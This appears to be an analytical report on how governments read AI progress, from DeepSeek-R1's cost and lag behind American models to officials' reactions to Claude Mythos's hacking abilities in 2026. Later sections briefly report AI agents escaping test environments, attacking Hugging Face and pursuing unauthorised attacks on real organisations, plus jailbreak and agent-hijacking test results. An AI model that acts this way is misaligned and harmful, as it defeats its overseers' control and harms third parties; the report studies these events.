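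The overall lag was probably longer than four months, however. Epoch AI estimated from V3 that DeepSeek was about six months behind, and Amodei compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older. Amodei thought reasoning models were at a temporary "crossover point". Companies had only just begun to spend on this kind of training, so an increase from $100,000 to $1 million still bought large gains, and any company with a strong base model could catch up. He expected the gap to widen as spending grew, as did Patel and colleagues. R1 matched o1, not the stronger o3, and in January nobody knew how long a Chinese company would need to match o3.

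People disagreed even more about what R1 implied for the future balance between the two countries. The Brookings Institution article *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek hadn't been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that the controls would matter more once the best models needed millions of chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

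### What it implied about spread

There was a stronger case for changing beliefs about how reasoning models would spread. Before R1, a company that wanted to build one had to guess at OpenAI's method. Now it could read a detailed description of DeepSeek's method or download the model itself. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September. A company could also use R1's written reasoning to train a smaller model. Epoch AI suggested that this was why OpenAI might want to keep its own models' reasoning secret.

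If V3 learned partly from OpenAI's answers, it is weaker evidence of China's independent ability but stronger evidence that AI abilities spread easily. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded from DeepSeek's use of other companies' models that the advantage of being first "may be limited" (quoted in Froman, 2025, *DeepSeek*).

This spread was also limited because few companies had a base model as good as V3, and building V3 had been most of the work. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output for R1 and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI thought this difference was mostly due to OpenAI's much larger profit margins rather than higher costs.

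### Does cheaper training mean faster progress?

o3 was already ahead of R1, so R1 did not surpass the best AI in the world. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which o1 scores 2.28 and o3 scores 2.51. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so o3 was about five months of normal progress ahead of o1, the model that R1 had matched.

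R1 could still have been a sign of faster progress to come:

1. DeepSeek showed that training a model of a given quality costs much less than people had thought.
2. Richer companies can use the same methods.
3. They will spend the savings on better models.
4. Therefore, the best models will improve faster than people had expected.

Sebastian Mallaby, also quoted by Froman, said researchers he had met were optimistic for two more reasons. Academics hoped cheaper training would let them test ideas they couldn't previously afford to test. R1 had also learned from reasoning that models had generated, which might solve a shortage of good training material.

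Amodei agreed with the second and third premises. He wrote that when training becomes more efficient, companies usually spend more on it, because better models are worth so much. He rejected the first premise. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled and was somewhat worse, and he counted the difference in quality as another factor of two. He therefore considered a model about eight times cheaper to be "on trend". He still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and wrote that DeepSeek's releases didn't change this. He did see it as new that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected savings.

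Amodei ran a competing company and was arguing for tighter export controls, and his fourfold figure was a guess. But his argument doesn't depend heavily on it. The trends in algorithms and computing prices that British officials had reported in 2023 together make training about 2.9 times cheaper each year. If an American model cost $40 million, which fits Amodei's "a few $10M's", this rate and Amodei's would predict these costs a year later:

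| Yearly fall in cost | Equally good model | Somewhat worse model, by Amodei's factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9-fold (British officials, 2023) | $14 million | $7 million |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | $10 million | $5 million |

V3's $5.6 million lies between the two predictions for the somewhat worse model. An official who had taken the British figures seriously therefore had little reason to expect faster progress because of V3's cost. Officials who had assumed that training would always cost about the same did have good reason to expect it, but they could have corrected that assumption by reading the British paper 15 months earlier.

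The more surprising result may have been that such simple rewards could produce long, careful reasoning in R1-Zero. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether the leading companies already knew this or Amodei was playing it down. OpenAI had not published enough about o1 for outsiders to tell. For officials who had relied on public research, R1-Zero was some evidence that progress would be fast on problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues predicted that machines would surpass people at such problems, but warned that the method would be hard to extend to tasks like writing, where models can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

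### Later evidence on efficiency

Before DeepSeek existed, researchers had already established that training gets cheaper every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a much faster rate for language models. Their central estimate was a sixfold fall in training computation each year, but the plausible range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. By the central estimate, V3 was not unusually cheap, which supports Amodei's view.

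They also found signs that AI progress had sped up. From about April 2024, the best models improved almost twice as fast as before, at 0.69 a year on their scale compared with 0.35. The change came nine months before R1, so R1 can't have caused it. It may be a false alarm, because their method found a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that efficiency gains are the same for everyone. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements on small models, used published estimates for others, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more in larger training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This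 conclusion depends on extrapolating to much larger models than they tested. If it is right, Mallaby's academics will gain less from new methods than the largest companies do, and efficiency gains will slow if those companies stop increasing their computing power.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to AI's recent progress. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the best in the world, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 30 times as large as V3's and, at V3's cost per operation, would cost about $160 million. Amodei had expected companies to put their savings into training runs costing billions. Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic made much of its progress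 without runs that large, although he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

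## How governments read DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term. American leaders' best-known reactions came a week later. On 27 January, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value because investors were worried about DeepSeek, as Meyer reported in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025).

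Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, responded that Monday to "today's announcement" from DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Record. R1 had been out for a week by then, and DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million cost figure in December, so Schumer was probably reacting to the market and the headlines.

### The week of 27 January

Trump discussed DeepSeek that evening in a speech to House Republicans in Miami. He said he had been reading about a Chinese company with "a faster method of AI and much less expensive method", according to the official transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025). He added that nobody really knew whether this was true. He called the release a "wake-up call for our industries", but also said, "We're always first."

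Trump used "faster" to describe a way of making AI, not the pace of AI progress, and he expected companies to use it to get the same result for less money. Dario Amodei, writing that week, expected them to spend the savings on better models. If Trump was right, AI would get cheaper but would not reach new levels of ability any sooner.

The next day, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, estimated in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that America was three to six months ahead, because R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. He thought Chinese companies were "catching up very, very fast", and that American ones had been complacent and hadn't realised how close their rivals were. He expected American developers to copy DeepSeek's efficient methods but still need large data centres. He also said there was "substantial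 evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their answers.

Schumer returned to the subject on Tuesday. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said DeepSeek had done "something few could have imagined" by building an efficient chatbot at a much lower cost. He concluded that China was catching up and warned, without giving a date for AGI, that this was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first.

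In both speeches, Schumer repeated a comparison with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Sputnik and R1 both came as surprises, but the Soviet Union was ahead when it launched Sputnik, while R1 matched a model that an American company had already released.

Other members of Congress were less sure what DeepSeek had achieved. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek said. Senator John Cornyn had heard that China might be lying. He thought that if the claims were true, it was good news that American companies could build on the new technology.

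House Speaker Mike Johnson accused China of stealing intellectual property and trying to "get a leg up on us on AI", according to the law firm Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). Senator Hawley's office announced a bill to cut American AI development off from China (*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025).

Most of these statements are easy to sort into beliefs about pace, standing, spread and danger, with claims about cost counted under spread.

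| Speaker | Claim | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Companies can get the same result for less money | Spread |
| Trump | American industry must focus on "competing to win" | Standing |
| Sacks | The United States leads by three to six months | Standing |
| Sacks | DeepSeek found efficient methods and probably copied OpenAI's models | Spread |
| Schumer | China is catching up | Standing |
| Schumer | DeepSeek's chatbot cost much less than American ones | Spread |
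| Schumer | China must not reach AGI first | Standing, and weakly pace |
| Johnson | China threatens the American economy and American security | Danger and standing |
| Cornyn | American companies can build on DeepSeek's technology | Spread |
| Senator Mike Rounds | The United States is on the right track but has to stay ahead | Standing |
| Hawley | China will use the money and data its AI receives against America | Danger |

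None of these politicians said that R1 had made them expect more capable AI sooner. Only Schumer's remark about AGI concerns timing at all, and he could have made it whether he expected AGI in five years or in 30. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, joined Schumer, a Democrat, in stressing that America had to lead.

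An official might have said nothing new about AI's pace after R1 because he already thought it was very fast. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had called the speed of change "breathtaking" three months before R1. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he warned that a given use of AI could look fundamentally different six weeks later, and that AI's growth was very uncertain. R1 would have added little to that view. But Sullivan left office the day R1 was released, so his speech isn't evidence of what Trump's officials had expected.

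### The House committee's report

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published its investigation of DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. The report opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who said some in the industry claimed an 18-month lead over China but "it's closer to three months" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The committee offered no measurement to support either number.

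Lee Kai-fu, head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gave a similar estimate. He told Reuters that the gap had been six to nine months but was now three months in some areas, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months*. Both men worked in the industry and could gain from saying the gap was small. An American executive might want government support, and a Chinese one might want customers.

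The committee's four findings were mostly about other matters:

| Finding | Belief |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China | Danger |
| It censors and manipulates answers, as Chinese law requires | Danger |
| DeepSeek very probably distilled American models | Spread |
| It appears to rely on Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that the United States restricts | Standing |

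The committee relied on American companies for its third finding. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and used its models to grade and filter training data. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts. Its fourth finding used SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half of these were H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until the day before the committee published.

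The committee described R1 as largely a copy of American work, but also as a warning that China could innovate rapidly despite American controls. These conclusions are in tension, though both can be partly true. The more DeepSeek depended on copying, the less R1 showed that China could overtake the United States, because a company that learns from its rivals' answers has to wait for the rivals to produce them.

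The committee's first set of remedies was meant to slow China down and keep its models out of the American government. It recommended that the United States:

- give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls
- extend the controls to more chips, including the H20, and keep and expand those on chipmaking equipment
- control remote access to data centres that use American chips
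- reward whistleblowers who report smuggling, and require chips to carry location checks when they go to countries where smuggling is likely
- set security standards to protect American models from distillation and theft
- ban federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models

The government had already acted on one of these. On 15 April the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell H20s to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. Nvidia expected this to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter.

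The second set of remedies prepared for the possibility that the controls would fail. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted security agencies to monitor China's progress towards "highly advanced AI systems (such as artificial general intelligence)", include advanced AI in war games and prepare contingency plans. Like calls to race to AGI, these recommendations are only weak evidence of how fast the committee expected AI to progress. It set no date for AGI. It wrote only that AI "continues to advance", and didn't say how quickly or whether R1 had changed its view.

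Data was also the main concern at a House Science Committee hearing a week before the report. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a background in software, called DeepSeek a "backdoor" to Americans' sensitive information. He said the risk would grow as AI agents began to book people's travel and manage their finances (The Washington Times, April 2025).

Long after January, the House Select Committee on the CCP was still treating R1 as a matter of rivalry and danger. In a letter to the Commerce Department about records it had obtained from Nvidia, the committee argued that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1". It also cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 wrote less secure code for users who identified themselves with groups such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, though CrowdStrike could not establish why.

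### Katrina Mulligan's account

Before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, OpenAI had told some senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Katrina Mulligan, its head of federal partnerships, said at a conference in Washington in June 2025 that her team gave these briefings before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, according to The Washington Times (July 2025). The officials included some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy.

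Mulligan said DeepSeek appeared five months later. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed 130 days later, a little over four months. The interval is slightly longer if counted from the briefings, which took place earlier, but both intervals fit the estimate. Mulligan's colleague Chris Lehane told a radio interviewer on 30 January that OpenAI had released "a version of this four or five months ago" (WGBH, 2025).

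Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected that the first company to catch up would be Chinese. She called this a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the US government. OpenAI also told the House committee that DeepSeek was the first company to deploy a model replicating its o-series.

The briefing correctly forecast that capabilities would spread, but its audience seems to have assumed that the first company to match o1 would be American. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance that Chinese companies were close behind and an 80% chance that they were far behind. The chance that one of them would be the first to match o1 might be 30% if they were close and only 3% if they were far behind. Seeing R1 would then multiply the odds that they were close by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4, and raise the official's belief from 20% to 71%.

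DeepSeek-R1 would have given an official little reason to change their view of how fast AI was advancing. OpenAI had already shown what a reasoning model could do, and DeepSeek matched it about when expected.

The account should be treated with caution because Mulligan gave it about nine months after the briefings and worked for a company that was seeking government contracts. The reported version includes no confirmation from the officials who were present. How well the account fits events also depends on which model is used as the starting point, since R1 came only about five weeks after the December version of o1 and had not caught up with o3.

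OpenAI had also mostly briefed different people from those who reacted in January. At the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), Mulligan said the change of president had interrupted such conversations for six months or more, and the companies had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters". Trump's officials may therefore have been surprised by something their predecessors had partly expected. On the same panel, the former Republican congressman Charlie Dent said "everybody was taken aback" by DeepSeek. He thought people were frightened because its technology might be good enough even if it wasn't the best.

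Michael Kuiken of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission said people should not be surprised if China took different routes to AGI. In an interview with The Washington Times in May 2025, he argued that export controls push Chinese engineers to look for methods that American companies, with fewer constraints, have less reason to try.

### Reactions in China, India and Europe

Governments outside the United States had less reason to ask whether America was still ahead, and India's government was more interested in cost. In late January, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, answered critics who thought India was spending too little on AI by pointing to DeepSeek's low training costs. He believed capable AI could spread to more countries, since India could afford a good model if one cost a few million dollars.

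Three weeks after R1's release, Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris summit that the AI race was "far from over". She was talking about Europe's standing, and R1 would have supported her claim, since a company outside the United States had just caught up with a leading American model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang on the day the company released R1, and another with President Xi Jinping and leading business figures on 17 February. The invitations show political approval, but not what Xi or Li expected of AI.

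Xi said more in April, when the Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. According to the official account, he said the technology was evolving rapidly, though he did not link this to R1. He also told officials to recognise the gaps in China's abilities and called for self-reliance. He was more modest about China's position than American politicians were. Nine days earlier, the House committee's report had put the gap between the two countries at perhaps three months.

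In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, American senators cited Xi's instructions at the same meeting as evidence of Chinese ambition (Senator Young's office, 2025). The passage was about China's strategy of competing for AI leadership by building open-source models into applications and services.

### The American evaluations of 2025 and 2026

The US government began to measure the gap itself in 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September, reports these results:

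| Measure | DeepSeek's models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | Best model well behind | Best model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Cost of similar performance | Best model cost more | One model cost 35% less on average |
| Harmful requests answered after a common trick to bypass safeguards | 94% (most secure model) | 8% |
| Likelihood that agents follow malicious instructions | 12 times as high (most secure model) | Baseline |

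Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Eight months earlier, Sacks had described Chinese companies as "hot on our heels". American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, including GPT-5, which partly justified the change of tone. But "far behind" does not specify how many months the lead was. Lutnick was also arguing that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and the test results on hijacking and harmful requests supported that argument regardless of the size of the lead.

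CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A country's models can spread quickly even when they are less capable than its rivals', especially if anyone can download them.

In its next evaluation of a major DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated the lag in months. It gave each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, as designers of school tests do for students and questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference:

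chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

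V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked comparable to American models that were only two months old. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, so its figure is probably the better guide, even though the US government has an interest in showing an American lead.

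The evaluation was more favourable to DeepSeek on cost than the 2025 one. V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Current estimates of the lag

Other analysts find a shorter lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between each open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well on a common index. The leading closed models were American.

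| Chinese open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93 days. Estimates made on the day of a Chinese release, like most of those in January 2025, therefore measure the lag at its smallest. Raschka also warned that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything.

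The United States trailed China in open-weight models. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost three months further back than K3.1 Pro. An official who cares which country's models developers worldwide can download and adapt would therefore put China ahead.

The estimates from 2026 differ partly because they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from a Mozilla report. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, but this measures scores rather than time. On Raschka's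 index, K3.1 Pro scored about 8% less than the leading American model, which corresponded to a lag of three months.

Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. They also argued against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was made. If they are right, China has caught up more since R1 than the fall from 130 days to 64 suggests.

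American officials' January 2025 estimate of how far China trailed has held up fairly well. Sacks's range of three to six months includes Raschka's figure for December 2026 and is not far below CAISI's eight months, while the 18-month lead that some in the industry had claimed now looks much too long. Sacks's remark that China was catching up "very, very fast" has held up less well. If the lag had kept shrinking as it seemed to between late 2024 and R1, from a year or more to about four months, Chinese models would have taken the lead during 2025. OpenAI had given officials a range in months in 2024 but was more careful by January 2026, when it called the race "complex and challenging to forecast" and said another "seismic shock" from China was possible, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026).

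## Claude Mythos and beliefs about danger in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, and within days senior American officials were discussing it with the heads of financial firms. They worried about what hackers could do with the model, which is a concern about danger and not necessarily about the pace of AI progress. Officials would change their beliefs about pace only if the model's hacking ability had arrived sooner than they expected.

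### What Mythos could do

Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike. Some unauthorised users reportedly got access anyway, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute when it tested o1, ran two kinds of test on Mythos. In the first, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded at the expert-level tasks 73% of the time, while no model could complete any of them before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*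 reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos later finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no human defenders, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it network access at the start. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system, such as a large bank's.

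Staff at the US National Security Agency tested Mythos and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it searched for flaws, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. But two weeks after the announcement, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency still had no access to the model, so its officials had to rely on what others told them.

### The British estimate of pace

AISI also measures how quickly AI is getting better at hacking. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimates how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the best models can handle one-hour tasks today, the best models a year from now would handle tasks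 of about 2.8 hours at the slower rate and 5.9 hours at the faster one.

AISI gave both an old and a new figure for the pace of AI, which government bodies rarely do. It revised its estimate two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Mythos can't have been the reason. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster revised trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether these results were the start of a new trend or a one-off.

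The estimate has several weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so those tasks couldn't measure how much more it could do. For most tasks, AISI used experts' guesses of how long they take instead of timing anyone. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, which made them look weaker than they were. Still, leaving out any one of the earlier models gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

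AISI later found a danger that this measure doesn't capture. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised attack.

### From Vance's speech to export controls

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order that AI companies test new models and share the results with the government. The next month in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety." Platformer recalled that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" when his department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. As late as 20 March 2026, the White House proposed a legal framework that would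 leave AI companies largely free to race against China.

The administration's approach changed quickly after the announcement on 7 April. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On 17 April, the administration met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It had earlier labelled his company a "supply chain risk", a label many saw as punishment for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. The administration was much friendlier after the meeting, though GZERO Media suggested that it may simply have wanted access to Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Bessent's worries about the financial system also helped reopen contact with Anthropic, because the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took them seriously.

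Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It was worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve the government. It had no specific legal authority to stop the expansion. In early May, the New York Times reported that officials were considering a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their new models.

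Then the plan stalled. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", in which a regulator would have to approve them before sale. Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, quickly played this down, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should do the testing. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that the Commerce Department's centre took down the announcement of its new testing agreements within days, and that staff got no explanation.

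Participants in the dispute agreed that the danger existed but disagreed about how to respond to it. Sacks opposed drug-style approval but also said that "we need to take steps now to harden our systems".

In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon raised safety concerns about the company with Bessent. The controls led to the company's Fable and Mythos models being taken down. Governments usually use export controls against rival countries, but these restricted an American developer after complaints about safety, so they are better read as reflecting a belief about danger than one about standing. The controls also worsened a quarrel between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

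### Trump's statements from September to November

By September, the public debate had moved well beyond Mythos. OpenAI had reported that experimental models had escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

Trump answered the next day in Ireland, saying that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", though he also said, "We can put guardrails" (ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). On 14 September he was much more dismissive, calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and saying the hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed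 was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

On 24 September, before a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Five days later, he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). When a reporter asked whether it was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding" (Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026)).

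In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said AI's risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails". He did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements".

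News outlets disagree about what Trump said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he objected to "robust" regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), which cites CBS News, also reports the word as "globalist". If he opposed only "globalist" rules, he could still accept strong American ones, but rejecting "anything to control" AI would leave little room for strong rules of either kind.

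Trump's tone clearly softened between September and November, but it's less clear that he changed his mind about the danger. In September he denied that AI would take over the world, and in November he spoke of unspecified "bad elements". Someone could hold both views, for example by thinking that robot uprisings are fantasy but AI-assisted hacking is real. Trump had also mentioned guardrails the day before he began writing about a hoax.

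### Danger, standing and pace

Most of these statements are about danger or standing:

| Speaker and date (2026) | Claim | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, around 1 May | Someone could use AI to create a threat "10 times worse than Covid" | Danger |
| Bessent, around 1 May | "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" | Standing |
| Sacks, May | Chinese and other models will have advanced hacking abilities within about six months | Spread and danger |
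| Chen Yixin, China's security minister, September | Foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order | Danger |
| Trump, 13 September | The United States leads China and should keep its lead | Standing |
| Trump, 14 September | Fear of an AI takeover is a hoax | Danger (denied) |
| Trump, 8 November | The risks are manageable | Danger |
| Trump, 8 November | Rules must not put the United States far behind China | Standing |
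| Trump, 19 November | AI has "some bad elements" | Danger |

Chinese officials also warned about Mythos. Chen singled out Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. But no speaker in the table claims that AI was improving faster than they had expected.

Sacks estimated that other developers would catch up with Mythos in six months, a period that ended in November 2026. His estimate fits AISI's measurements fairly well. In July, AISI reported that two leading Chinese open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap also applied to Mythos, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

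Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, made the clearest claim about pace. He told GZERO Media that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful as Mythos in four months and eight times as powerful in a year. That is a doubling every four months, slightly faster than AISI's estimate for hacking. But McGuire didn't explain what he meant by "powerful", and AISI's figure covers only one kind of task.

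Trump came closest to commenting on pace on 29 September, when a reporter asked what a bad actor could do with AI. He talked instead about good actors, who he said were "finding solutions to problems that they never thought even possible". This suggests that AI had exceeded some people's expectations, but he didn't say how quickly or when, and his main example was medicine. He was not reacting to the best-known mathematical results of that autumn, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, because they came later.

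### Voters as a rival explanation

The administration may have changed its tone because voters disliked AI. Even in April, only a minority of Americans viewed it positively. A growing number feared for their jobs, and many blamed data centres for rising energy costs. McGuire thought opposing all regulation would soon be "politically untenable". Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, gave three other causes: Mythos, new AI rules in other countries, and Sacks's departure from his White House post in March, which left the industry with one fewer ally there.

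Mythos is the best explanation for the events of April. Voters already disliked AI when the White House published its hands-off framework on 20 March, and their views are unlikely to have changed much in the following three weeks. The first steps also make little sense as a way to win votes, because a meeting with finance leaders and a limit on access to one model would do nothing for people worried about their electricity bills or jobs.

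Public opinion explains Trump's September posts even less well. Data centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections, and Republicans were trying to appear concerned about AI. The posts made this harder, according to The New Republic's *Trump's Angry New Tirades on AI Wreck GOP Midterm Strategy* (2026). A president following public opinion would hardly have picked that moment to call the fears a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attack on his legacy.

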